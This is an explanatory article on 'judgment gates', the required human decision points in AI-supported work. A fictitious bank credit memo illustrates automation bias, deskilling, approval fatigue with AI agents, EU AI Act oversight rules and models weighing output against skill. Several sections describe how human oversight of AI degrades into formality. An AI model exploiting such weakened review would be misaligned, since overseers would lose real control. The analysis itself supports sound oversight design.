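# Judgment gates: required human decisions in AI-supported work and their effect on performance and skill

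## What a judgment gate is

A judgment gate is a point in an AI-supported process that work cannot pass until a person has made and recorded a decision. For example, a bank may let an AI system draft a loan assessment but hold the draft until an analyst has ruled on it. Gates are meant to stop AI errors from going through, make somebody answerable for the result and, in some designs, keep people able to do the work themselves. A gate that serves one of these aims may not serve the others, and every gate takes up people's time.

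### A credit memo, three ways

In a credit memo, a bank analyst describes a borrower's finances and recommends whether to lend. In a fictitious example, a furniture maker applies for a loan and a first-year analyst is assigned the memo. An AI system reads the company's accounts and writes a draft. The draft shows earnings of €1.2 million against yearly debt payments of €0.8 million, a coverage ratio of 1.5. The bank's minimum is 1.25, so the draft recommends approval. But €0.4 million of those earnings came from the one-time sale of a warehouse. Without the sale, earnings are €0.8 million and the ratio is 1.0, which is below the bank's minimum.

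Under an approval gate, the analyst sees the draft first. She can accept, change or reject it, and the memo goes to the credit committee only after she has recorded her decision. She will find the warehouse if she goes back to the accounts, but the gate does not require her to.

Under a commit-first gate, she gets the accounts without the AI's draft. She works out a coverage ratio and a recommendation and enters both before she sees the draft. If she entered 1.0, her figure differs from the AI's and somebody has to explain the difference. If she made the same mistake as the AI and counted the warehouse as ordinary earnings, the figures match, and the mistake goes through looking better supported than before.

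The bank could also set an unaided interval, a fixed share of cases or a fixed period in which staff must work without the AI. The analyst might write every tenth memo from scratch, or all of her memos in one week of each quarter. Like the other two arrangements, this one holds the memo until she has made up her own mind, but it is not strictly a checkpoint because she has no AI output to judge.

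### When a human step counts as a gate

Many workflows involve a person but have no judgment gate. *LERA* (2026), a proposal for the structure of automated systems, sets two conditions for human judgment to govern a process: it must come before execution, and the system must be unable to bypass it. A step that staff can skip fails the second condition, even if it is called "approval" or "review". If the furniture maker's memo goes to the committee automatically after 24 hours unless the analyst objects, she takes part in the process but does not control it. An audit of memos after the bank has paid out the money fails the first condition because it can't stop the loan, though it may improve next year's lending.

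*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a framework for safety-critical engineering, also requires a record. Before work that needs human judgment goes out, an identified and authorised person must perform a recorded act, and the record must also show what the AI contributed. The person can either accept something the AI made, which is an approval gate, or produce the work using only advice from the AI (options, summaries, warnings). The second version is still not a commit-first gate, because an analyst who writes a memo with the AI's notes open has already seen its suggestions.

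A step can meet all these conditions and still involve very little judgment. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* describes a hypothetical AI system that sorts students' requests for support, assigns each a priority and drafts a reply. A member of staff sees a summary and chooses whether to approve, edit or refer. A workflow diagram would show a human decision point, but in a busy office the review can amount to a quick click, and the member of staff may be unable to see what the summary left out.

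### Errors, responsibility and skill

The bank might place a gate in front of the analyst for any of three reasons. It may want her to catch mistakes like the one about the warehouse. It may want a named employee to be accountable for the recommendation if the loan goes bad. Or it may want her to learn to assess borrowers and keep that skill. A gate that serves one of these purposes can fail completely at another.

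Responsibility is the easiest of the three to secure, since a record is enough. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* guarantees that an authorised person released the work, but states that "Human authority does not imply human correctness". If the analyst accepts the draft after twenty seconds, the bank has its signature, and the committee receives the coverage ratio of 1.5 whether or not it is correct.

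A gate can also serve only one of two purposes, catching errors or maintaining skill. Suppose the approval screen highlights every unusual item in the earnings and requires the analyst to confirm each one. She would probably catch the warehouse sale, but she would also be learning to respond to highlights, and might never learn to read a set of accounts for items that will not recur. In the unaided interval, writing a memo from scratch gives her practice, but she checks none of the AI's drafts, and her own memos that week may contain more mistakes than the AI's would have.

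*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) derives a conflict of this kind mathematically. It models an organisation that relies on a checker that sometimes fails, and the organisation must decide how much to invest in human expertise. The more precise the checker, the fewer additional errors an extra unit of human skill removes. The organisation therefore invests no more in skill than it would with a worse checker, and typically less, so it can have less expertise available when the checker next fails. The proof applies to a model organisation and assumes that human expertise also adds information while the checker is working, but it shows that the two aims can conflict even when nobody is careless.

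### Relying too much and too little

Whether a gate catches errors depends largely on how people treat the AI's output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) describes its two common forms: errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because no alert appeared, and errors of commission, in which a person abandons a correct judgment to follow wrong advice.

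The analyst can make both kinds of error. If the furniture maker sells most of its output to a single retailer and the draft has no warning about it, she may not look for the problem, which is an error of omission. If she calculates a ratio of 1.0 but replaces it with the draft's 1.5, she makes an error of commission. A commit-first gate still allows errors of commission if people can revise their answers after seeing the AI's version.

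Overreliance means accepting wrong AI advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct AI advice. Both terms describe what happened in a given case, whereas automation bias is a disposition. An analyst who deletes a correct warning about the retailer because she distrusts the software has under-relied on it, and the bank may lose as much money as in the warehouse example.

A bank therefore cannot judge its gate by counting how often analysts overrule the AI. A high rate may come from vigilance or stubbornness, and a low rate from good drafts or inattention. To distinguish between these causes, someone has to determine which drafts were right. Even that leaves some doubt, because a person can correctly accept or reject advice by accident, as Greengrass points out.

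### Performance with the AI and skill without it

Aided performance is how quickly and how well a person works with the AI available. Unaided skill is how well the same person does the task without it. After a year with the drafting system, the analyst might finish five sound memos a week where her predecessors finished two. That output depends on both the analyst and the software, so the bank can learn little from it about what would happen if the software went down or made a mistake that only an experienced analyst could spot.

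Greengrass draws on research on learning to explain why good AI-aided work can hide weak skill. Conditions that make learning take more effort can also help people retain what they learn and apply it to new cases, and AI support may remove that effort. Two clinicians or analysts can reach the same decision with the AI's help after doing very different amounts of thinking, and an evaluation based only on the decision will score them equally.

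Three terms describe what may then go wrong, and Greengrass credits the physicians Berzin and Topol with introducing them together. Deskilling is the loss of a skill a person once had. In *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025) say it typically results from reduced practice, and they list skill decay, skill erosion and skill fade as other names for it. Sociologists of work use the word in an older sense, to mean breaking a job into standard tasks that require less expertise. In that sense, a bank could deskill the analyst's job on the day it installs the software, well before any analyst has lost a skill.

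Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work that would have taught it. This is the more obvious danger for a first-year analyst, who has few skills to lose because she is still learning. *Flight rules for clinical AI* makes the same point about younger doctors. Never-skilling is also harder to detect. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, suggests that assessments miss it when they assume prior competence, because a skill that never formed cannot decline. Mis-skilling is learning the AI's errors. If the analyst reads fifty drafts that treat property sales as ordinary earnings, she may come to believe that this is correct and keep doing it when she works without the AI.

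Never-skilling can also affect senior professionals. Greengrass argues that an experienced doctor is like a novice when faced with an unfamiliar presentation, and that doctors may ask AI for the most help in those cases. Greengrass presents this as a proposition that still needs testing. By the same reasoning, a banker who has spent twenty years making loans to manufacturers could fail to learn how to assess a shipping company.

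A single test without the AI may not show whether a person has lost a skill or never had it, since severe cases of either can look the same. Greengrass predicts that during retraining, someone who once had the skill should recover it faster than someone learning it for the first time. The distinction affects the remedy, because a bank can refresh a lapsed skill with occasional practice but has to teach a missing one.

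There is little evidence so far that AI causes never-skilling or deskilling in working professionals. *AI as Teammate* reports that there is no direct evidence of never-skilling in clinical trainees. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) finds that the evidence for deskilling consists of one contested observational study of colonoscopy, an analogy with aviation, and some small or correlational results.

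### Other names for the same thing

"Judgment gate" is not an established research term, and "gate" has several meanings. In *When Not to Automate* (2026), gates are scored stages in an organisation's decision about whether to automate a task at all. For example, an assessor rates from 1 to 5 how much expert judgment the task requires and notes whether a manual backup exists. The gates in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) are closer to the ones in the credit memo. In its AI-assisted social science workflow, the lead researcher must make certain decisions before seeing the resulting estimates. This resembles a commit-first gate, but it hides the outcome of the analysis, and the researcher may already have the AI's proposal. The study did not measure how long researchers spent at each gate or what they attended to, so it provides evidence about the layout of the workflow but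 not about the quality of the judgment.

Most of what is known about gates comes from four literatures, each with its own vocabulary. Research on human oversight covers how a person can supervise an AI system effectively. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of people who oversee AI in their everyday jobs, notes that empirical work in this area often deals with human-AI interaction in general and typically consists of short laboratory studies. Work on cognitive forcing examines interface steps that make a person think before accepting an answer, such as a delay or a required first guess. Automation research, which includes the idea of automation bias, has long examined what happens to pilots and plant operators when machines take over routine control. The fourth literature is medical education, where much of the discussion of never-skilling takes place.

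These literatures overlap only partly. Natali and colleagues, writing about medicine alone, complain that the field "lacks a cohesive vocabulary". Anyone who wants to know whether gates work therefore has to check what each experiment imposed. A ten-second delay before advice appears is cognitive forcing, but it is not a gate if the participant can then carry on without recording a decision.

### What the EU AI Act requires

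Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design the AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Overseers must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias, but requires only that the system enable overseers "to remain aware" of this tendency.

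These provisions give a person powers but do not require their use in every case, so Article 14 does not impose a judgment gate in general. It does impose one for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

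Article 14 does not require anyone to maintain the overseers' skill. Article 26 comes closer because, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, it requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. One could argue that a deployer breaches this duty if it lets the overseers' competence lapse. But the article does not require overseers to practise or be tested without the AI.

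The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending law of 2026, did not change the wording of either article, as the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. It did soften a neighbouring duty on AI literacy, so providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee any specific level of it. According to the recitals in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), stringent duties did not suit every organisation and added to the burden of compliance, particularly for smaller firms. AI literacy would in any case be a poor substitute for professional skill, since an analyst can understand language models well and still misread a balance sheet.

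The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 14* page, Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems under Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I, which concerns AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery. The Annex III date had been 2 August 2026, and the National Law Review lists credit assessment among the postponed uses. But the Annex III entry on credit concerns the creditworthiness of natural persons, so it probably wouldn't cover a memo on a furniture company, though it would cover the same software if the bank used it to score households.

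## Design choices in a gate and what each is expected to do

The designer of a gate has to decide when the person sees the AI's output, what the person must then do, which cases stop at the gate, and what happens after a refusal. Most predictions about these choices come from research on memory and older work on industrial automation. Neither field tested judgment gates, so the findings give reasons to expect an effect but don't show how large it would be in a bank or a hospital.

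### Before or after the AI's output

The main reason for using a commit-first gate is that the first number or opinion people see can influence their later judgment, an effect called anchoring. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend that people record their own view before they see the AI's, to prevent anchoring and leave an audit trail. A bank that stores an analyst's first answer, the AI's answer and her final decision can count how often she replaced a correct ratio with a wrong one. With an approval gate, the bank has only her final decision, so it can't tell whether she agreed with the AI's draft or gave in to it.

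Seeing the output first also has advantages. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that people often find it easier to judge a concrete result than to state the rule behind their judgment. They write about software, but the point also applies to credit memos. A credit committee may be unable to list everything a good memo should cover, yet still notice when one omits the borrower's main customer. For such open-ended work, a commit-first gate is practical only for part of the decision. The analyst can commit to a ratio and a recommendation in a few minutes, but writing the whole memo first would use up most of the time the AI saves.

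AI agents complicate the choice of where to place a gate, because they carry out tasks in many steps with little human direction, and some of those steps may be making payments or deleting files. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, name three ways to oversee agents: steering them, monitoring them in real time and auditing them afterwards. An audit comes too late to be a gate. Steering and monitoring become gates only at points where the agent has to wait for a person to record a decision, so someone has to choose those points.

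### Accepting, explaining or producing

A gate may require the analyst to accept the draft, explain why she accepts it, or produce her own answer. To accept the furniture maker's memo, she only has to find a coverage ratio of 1.5 believable. To explain her acceptance, she has to say why earnings will stay at €1.2 million, and she may come across the warehouse sale while looking for a reason. To calculate the ratio herself, she first has to decide which earnings to count.

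A required explanation is easy to fake because the reviewer can paste in reasons from the draft or have a chatbot write new ones. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking more pointed questions at high-stakes moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?", which a pasted summary would answer less well.

The two human roles in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* are C[adjudicate], in which a person accepts an AI-made draft, possibly after revising it, and C[assist], in which a person produces the work with AI advice. An organisation uses C[assist] when it does not allow anything the AI made to become the deliverable. It uses C[adjudicate] when it allows this but has no reliable automatic check to replace the person's decision.

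The framework's test case divided a structural analysis of part of a wing spar, the main beam of an aircraft wing, into 17 units of work. In four units, the study's author judged AI-made drafts, for example deciding whether AI-generated geometry suited the analysis. In six, he made the decision himself with AI advice, for example on how to interpret the results. Another six used established software without AI. In the last unit, an automatic gate admitted an AI-written design program after it passed 23 checks.

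The framework deals with authority and evidence, and its guarantee does not depend on anyone learning from the work. But the two roles exercise different abilities. An adjudicator practises finding faults in finished work. A person who produces the deliverable also has to choose a method, organise the evidence and reach a conclusion, so C[assist] should preserve more of the skill needed to work alone.

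How much practice a gate provides, beyond the formal act of producing a judgment, depends on the AI's advice. In the wing-spar case, the AI compiled the evidence and proposed findings for several of the judgments that the author then made. Someone who retypes a proposed finding has formally produced the judgment but gets little practice at judging. The framework allows organisations to require an independent judgment before the person sees the AI's proposal, but its guarantee does not depend on this safeguard.

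### Why producing an answer should teach more

People tend to remember information better when they generate it than when they read it, which psychologists call the generation effect. *Learning how to learn* (2007) gives the example of a learner who fills in the missing letters of "banana" and later recalls the word better than a learner who read it whole. The classic reference is a 1978 paper by Slamecka and Graf. Schindler (2023) describes the usual design, in which one group reads a pair of words and another sees the first word but has to generate the second.

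*The generation effect* (2007), a meta-analysis of 445 effect sizes from 86 studies, found that people who generated material scored an average of 0.40 standard deviations higher on a later test than people who read it. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who generated the material would outscore about 66% of those who read it. The effect varied considerably with the conditions. A larger meta-analysis, *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint* by McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues, used 310 experiments to compare competing explanations.

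Word lists are very different from credit analysis, so results on longer material matter more here. Schindler found an advantage of 0.41 for learning from texts, and extra time on the task did not explain it. That last point matters because a commit-first gate takes longer than an approval gate, and the extra time could otherwise account for any gain in learning. Still, remembering a text is different from assessing a borrower the analyst has never seen before.

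Research on retrieval practice leads to a similar prediction. People tend to retain more of what they have studied if they are then tested on it than if they study it again. Rowland (2014) describes this testing effect as robust across word lists, prose passages (e.g. Roediger and Karpicke, 2006) and non-verbal material. His meta-analysis, *The effect of testing versus restudy on retention*, found larger benefits when the initial test required recall rather than only recognition. Approving a draft resembles a recognition test, since the answer is on the screen and the analyst has to decide whether it looks right. A commit-first gate is closer to recall. The analogy is loose, because she is mostly applying a method to new accounts, not recalling an answer she once learned.

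Both effects fit what the psychologist Robert Bjork calls desirable difficulties, the effortful learning conditions that Greengrass also draws on. A gate that lowers output now might therefore improve unaided skill later. But a difficulty is desirable only if it prompts useful thinking and the learner can overcome it. A ten-second wait with nothing to do involves neither generation nor retrieval.

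Novices and experts need different gates. A first-year analyst who does not know how to treat one-time income cannot produce the right ratio, so she can only guess when given a blank box. She first needs worked examples that somebody has checked, then parts of a case to complete, then whole cases. Educational psychologists know a related pattern as the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps beginners stops helping people who already know the material. An experienced analyst knows the method and mainly needs to keep using it, so occasional full cases may be enough.

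Job titles are a poor guide to who needs which gate, because senior people can be novices on unfamiliar cases. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an experienced programmer who over-relies on an agent when writing in a new language. A bank could therefore match the gate to how familiar the analyst is with the type of case.

### Why automation leaves the hard cases

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the best-known argument that automation undermines the people who supervise it. The paper discusses operators of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, who then has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

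Automating the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder, because taking over from the system requires skills that monitoring it does not exercise. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and people retrieve knowledge less efficiently when they rarely need it, so an expert who has spent a long period monitoring may have become a beginner again. Operators are also likely to take over when something has gone wrong and the process needs unusual actions. They need more skill than average at that point, but they probably have less.

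Monitoring an automated system is difficult. Bainbridge cited vigilance research which found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a source where little happens. She added that operators have to check a system which the plant bought because it does the job better than they do. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI and cites GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions on which human experts score about 65% and the leading model in 2026 about 94%. Those scores measure knowledge, not oversight, so the claim that reviewers are becoming worse at their task needs separate evidence.

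Bainbridge also described what medical educators now call never-skilling. Former manual operators could supervise the first automated plants because they already knew the process, but there was concern that later generations would lack that knowledge. She thought computer advice would not supply it, because an operator who follows advice "is getting no practice in being 'intelligent'". This is a reason to doubt that C[assist] preserves as much skill as unaided work.

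Bainbridge's main remedy was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or to give them simulator practice where that was impossible. The equivalent in a bank would be a period of work without AI. The closest case in practice is aviation, which mandates some manual flying. Bainbridge supported her argument with earlier studies and plant experience, but she did not test the remedy. Her paper also concerns continuous processes such as steering a chemical reaction, where timing matters more than in reading a set of accounts.

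### Which cases stop at the gate

A gate on every case is simple to enforce, but reviewers end up giving routine work as much attention as dangerous work. Krentsel and colleagues treat human judgment as a scarce resource and argue that people should keep authority over high-stakes decisions. A bank might therefore require human approval only for loans above €500,000. But somebody has to define "high-stakes" in advance, and Krentsel and colleagues observe that a company may not realise refunds need human approval until an agent has issued its first four-figure one.

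Another option is to stop the cases in which the AI reports low confidence, but this misses mistakes the AI makes with high confidence. The draft with the warehouse sale, for example, contains a clean calculation and could easily come with a high confidence score. Agreement between several AI models is not a safe substitute, because their errors may be correlated. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models.

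A confidence threshold can still work if the organisation calibrates it against cases whose correct answers it knows. Suppose the bank fixes the threshold, draws k independent cases that the AI passed, and finds no errors. With 95% confidence, the true error rate among such cases is at most about 3/k. By the framework's calculation, the bank needs 299 error-free cases to claim an error rate of no more than 1%, and 2,995 to claim no more than 0.1%. The result applies only to that version of the AI and that population of borrowers, so the bank has to start the count again if it changes the model or takes on a new type of customer.

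The wing-spar study used missing evidence as a trigger for human review. One calculated stress was 246.5 megapascals, well below the allowable 469. But it had risen from 182.6 when the software divided the structure into smaller elements, and a rule set before the run allowed a change of only 5%. The automatic evaluator withheld a pass and left the question to the engineer. A bank could write a similar rule to stop any memo in which the software cannot trace each item of earnings to a recurring source, regardless of the ratio.

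If only difficult or doubtful cases reach the analyst, the bank recreates the problem that Bainbridge described, because she handles the exceptions without the routine cases that would teach her what is normal. Random selection gives her ordinary cases as well as strange ones, and it lets the bank estimate the AI's error rate on cases that nobody had reason to suspect. However, it will miss most of the dangerous cases, so the bank could send the analyst every large loan plus a random sample of the rest.

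### What the person sees and how long they have

An analyst can catch the warehouse error only if she can see the accounts. If the gate shows her only the draft and a summary, she can catch only the mistakes visible in the AI's own description of its work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers relied on an agent's plan to tell them what it would do and assumed that code was correct because it passed its tests. They also warn that explanations can be wrong and can lead people to trust output more than they should. Their proposals include showing several options instead of one recommendation and comparing an agent's summary with the raw log of its actions.

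Directing attention to the parts that need judgment saves time but can leave some questions that neither the software nor the reviewer checks. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* calls this review narrowing. Suppose the bank's software checks the arithmetic and the analyst is told to check only the wording and the recommendation. Nobody then checks whether the earnings will recur.

In batch review, the agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all its changes together, so the reviewer can evaluate related actions side by side and is interrupted less often. However, a single click then approves many actions, and the reviewer may miss a bad one among them.

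A gate can set a maximum or a minimum time for a decision. Bainbridge reports that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, and that an operator who must act quickly has to decide on minimal information. An approval request with a 30-second countdown puts the reviewer in that position. A minimum time is one of the cognitive forcing steps that researchers have tested, but it doesn't guarantee that the reviewer uses the time to think. For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge concluded that only a reliable automatic response is adequate, and that nobody should build the plant if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

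### Refusing, and finding out who was right

A reviewer who rejects a draft needs another way to get the work done. In the wing-spar study, the design program could fail up to three times, after which an engineer would have written a replacement and put it through the same checks. If that had failed too, the work would have stopped. If a bank has no such fallback, its analyst can formally reject a draft memo, but she will feel considerable pressure to accept it when no colleague has time to write one by hand before the deadline. The pressure will be greater if approval takes one click and rejection requires a page of reasons.

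Mitchell and colleagues say that the overseer should not benefit from approving the output, and that employers should remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. A loan officer whose bonus depends on the number of loans issued would meet neither condition. However, a person with real power to refuse may use it against automation that works well. Bainbridge, for example, knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much people value their skills.

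A gate can teach the analyst more if she later learns whether she was right. Bainbridge wrote that operators' knowledge of a process develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness. In lending, that feedback is slow and incomplete. A borrower may default after three years or never, and the bank does not find out whether the companies it turned down would have repaid.

The AI's answer gives the analyst immediate feedback, but it is only a second opinion. If her 1.0 was right and she changes it to match the draft's 1.5, she learns the wrong lesson. A senior colleague could review a sample of her decisions, particularly those where she and the AI agreed, because otherwise nobody will find the mistakes they both made.

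Planted errors are a faster source of feedback. Mitchell and colleagues suggest inserting known mistakes into an agent's output and treating missed ones as a sign that the reviewer needs a break, a change of task or retraining. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failure, because operators would stop trusting the system. Both may be right, depending on how often errors are planted. A few planted errors, revealed straight after the decision, show the analyst how well she is checking. If they become common, she has reason to check every good draft again, and the bank loses the time it hoped to save.

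### Approval fatigue with AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make the old problem worse, summarizing their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". A person using an agent has to supervise it while also trying to get something done. The user approves so many permission requests that they stop paying attention, which is known as approval fatigue. The agent also produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them. As the user does less of the underlying work, they gradually lose the knowledge they would need to review it well.

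The paper proposes a feedback loop that Bainbridge's plants did not have. Developers may treat users' approvals as evidence of good performance and train later systems on them. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training will favour such output, and users will then review even less carefully. The paper contains no measurements of this effect.

Many of the remedies repeat choices already described, such as committing to an answer first and requiring verification before a consequential action. Others change the working day through enforced breaks, shared shifts, regular practice without AI, and rotation between doing the same task with and without AI. Mitchell and colleagues point out that breaks, rotation and planted errors keep working after a reviewer's judgment has started to slip. A question like "what would change your mind?" works only if the reviewer is alert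 enough to answer it properly, so a gate made up only of such questions is likely to fail when people are tired.

The paper answers several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that users evaluate a search engine's results but authorise an agent's actions, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. This reply relies partly on self-reports from current users, which cannot show how the same people will behave after several years. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues answer that such tools help but cannot fix exhaustion or a bad match between reviewer and task. A third is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They call this an assumption about future systems, while laws and safety frameworks require oversight now.

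The position paper argues that a human approval step needs support from the organisation around it, but it has no new data to show which remedies work. It also notes early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance.

### What the time adds up to

The time a gate adds is easiest to see in high-volume work. In a hypothetical example, a loan officer handles 40 small applications a day, and each takes 3 minutes with an approval decision or 8 minutes with a commit-first decision.

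- Approval on every case takes 40 × 3 = 120 minutes.
- Commit-first on every case takes 40 × 8 = 320 minutes.
- Commit-first on a random quarter, with approval on the rest, takes 10 × 8 + 30 × 3 = 170 minutes.

If p is the share of cases that go through the commit-first gate, the daily total is 120 + 200p minutes, so each additional tenth of the caseload adds 20 minutes. Sending a random quarter of cases through the gate adds 50 minutes and gives the officer ten full cases of practice a day, but it gives her much less protection against errors. If two of the 40 drafts contain a serious error, on average only 0.5 of those errors a day will go through the commit-first gate, and the other 1.5 will get the weaker check.

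These figures leave out the time spent settling disagreements. If the officer and the AI disagree on one commit-first case in ten, and each disagreement takes ten minutes to settle, that adds 40 minutes to the full gate and 10 to the random quarter. Doing the work and then checking the machine can also make results worse. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance fell with computer aid, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the workload.

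### How overload turns a gate into a formality

Suppose the bank introduces commit-first on every case but still gives the officer only the 120 minutes that approval used to take. She has 3 minutes for each of her 40 cases, and each needs 8. She can enter a plausible ratio, open the draft and adopt its figure, and the record will still show 40 independent judgments. An approval gate can weaken in the same way without any rule change. If faster drafting doubles the queue to 80 cases, she has 90 seconds for each in the same 120 minutes.

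Rare errors make this worse. If one draft in 100 is seriously wrong, the officer sees a bad one every two and a half days. On the other cases, skipping the accounts saves her a few minutes and nothing goes wrong, so even a conscientious person may come to read less. A compulsory form will not prevent this. Plants used to make operators keep a log so that they would pay attention, but Bainbridge remarked that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

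Mitchell and colleagues suggest that managers look for warning signs by tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, and whether complicated cases take longer than simple ones. Neither measure is conclusive, since officers also get faster with experience. The tracking is also workplace surveillance, and once it affects performance reviews, staff can defeat it by leaving a case open while they do something else.

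Starting from the time available is safer. A bank that can spare 140 minutes a day can use commit-first on a tenth of the 40 cases, and one that can spare 170 can use it on a quarter. If the caseload rises, the bank has to hire people, let applications wait or lower the share of commit-first cases. Otherwise its officers will have to cut the decisions short, even though the gate remains in the bank's procedures.

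### Predicted effects of common gates

The entries below are predictions from the learning research, the arguments about automation and the time example. They are not experimental results.

| Gate | Practice it should give | Cost for 40 cases a day | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval on every case | Some practice in finding faults, little in doing the work | 120 minutes | Routine clicking when errors are rare |
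| Approval with a written explanation | More, if the person writes the reasons unaided | Above 120 minutes | Reasons copied from the draft |
| Person produces the work with AI advice | Choosing a method and reaching a conclusion, less whatever the advice supplies | Near the cost of manual work, minus the time the advice saves | Advice retyped as a decision |
| Commit-first on every case | Regular full judgments, best with feedback | 320 minutes, plus disagreements | Placeholder answers under time pressure |
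| Commit-first on a random quarter, approval on the rest | Ten full judgments a day on a normal mix of cases | 170 minutes, plus disagreements | Most bad drafts face only approval |
| Approval on high-stakes or low-confidence cases only | Unusual cases, with little sense of what is normal | 12 minutes if 4 cases stop | Confident errors and badly drawn thresholds |
| Unaided interval | The whole task, including routine parts | Full manual time for the cases chosen | Managers cancel it in busy periods; novices repeat mistakes without feedback |

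## Mathematical models of output now against skill later

A gate takes up a bank's time from the first day, while any gain in skill builds over months or years. Whether the gain justifies the lost time depends on how large and how fast it is. Several groups of researchers published models in 2026 that compare the two. Their results follow from assumptions about work and learning, and none of the models tests a gate on real people.

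### One equation for output and one for skill

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, describe one worker with one skill, and one decision about how much of her work to give to AI. Her output at any moment, p, is

p = (1 − u)S + (a + bS − gu)u

and her skill changes at the rate

dS/dt = k[M(1 − u) − S].

The letters have these meanings:

- u is how intensively she uses AI, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (for the whole task).
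- S is her unaided skill, expressed as the output she would produce alone. The term (1 − u)S is the part of the work she still does herself.
- a is the AI's contribution regardless of who uses it.
- b is how much that contribution grows with her skill. An analyst who understands accounts gets more out of a draft memo because she can spot the warehouse sale.
- g makes each additional bit of AI use less valuable than the one before.
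- M is the skill she would reach without AI, and k is the speed at which her skill adjusts.

If u stays constant, skill approaches M(1 − u), so an analyst who gives half of her work to the AI ends up with half the skill she would otherwise have had. With k as a yearly rate, half of the remaining change happens every 0.69/k years. Because k is the same for learning and forgetting, she regains skill as fast as she lost it once she goes back to working alone.

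### Why a far-sighted manager may accept the loss

AI raises output on the first day, when the worker still has all her skill. The loss comes later, and managers usually value later output less, so a manager who foresees both the gain and the loss may still adopt AI.

In an example with invented numbers, M = 1, a = 0.9, b = 1, g = 0.4 and k = 0.3, and the manager discounts future output by 10% a year. The best policy in the model is to use AI at a constant intensity of about 0.19. Output rises at once from 1 to 1.15, then falls over the years to 0.97. The discounted total is 10.14, compared with 10.00 for never using AI. Caosun and Aral use the term "steady-state loss" for this outcome, in which a rational decision to adopt AI leaves the worker less productive than before. Warning the manager about deskilling would not change the outcome, because the manager already knows about it.

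The augmentation trap is a stricter condition, met when AI leaves a worker worse off over her whole career, by her own discounting, than she would have been without it. If she cares only about output, she cannot fall into the trap by her own choice, because she could have set her AI use, u, to zero. Somebody else must set it for her, typically a manager with a shorter horizon or a firm that ignores what her skill is worth to her outside the job.

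In one of the paper's examples, a manager who expects to stay three years sets AI use at 0.26, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 0.14. The worker's skill settles at 0.75 under the manager's policy and 0.86 under her own. The paper lists entry-level financial analysis with AI drafting as work where adopting AI is rational but lowers long-run output. That would cover the analyst's credit memos, but Caosun and Aral chose the example by judgment and did not measure it.

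### A gate as a cut in AI use

A gate lowers u if it makes the analyst do by hand some of the work she used to give to the AI. This is a natural extension of Caosun and Aral's model, but they do not model gates this way, and the numbers that follow are not theirs.

Let M = 1, a = 1.2, b = 0.3 and g = 0.4, and let the analyst start with full skill, S = 1. Without AI she would produce 1. With no gate she uses AI at an intensity of 0.5, and her output at the start is

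0.5 × 1 + (1.2 + 0.3 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 1.15.

A gate that halves her use to 0.25 gives

0.75 × 1 + (1.2 + 0.3 − 0.1) × 0.25 = 1.10.

So the gate lowers her output by 0.05 at first, or about 4%. In the long run her skill falls to 0.5 without the gate and to 0.75 with it. Her output then settles at 0.825 without the gate and 0.894 with it.

The gated analyst's output minus the ungated analyst's is 0.069 − 0.119e^(−kt). This difference reaches zero at about t = 0.55/k, when the gated analyst overtakes. By about t = 1.21/k, she has made up the output she lost while behind. If half of the skill adjustment takes a year, these points come after about 9 and 21 months. The table shows both versions of the analyst under that assumption. Its last column gives the gate's accumulated gain or loss, in months of unaided output.

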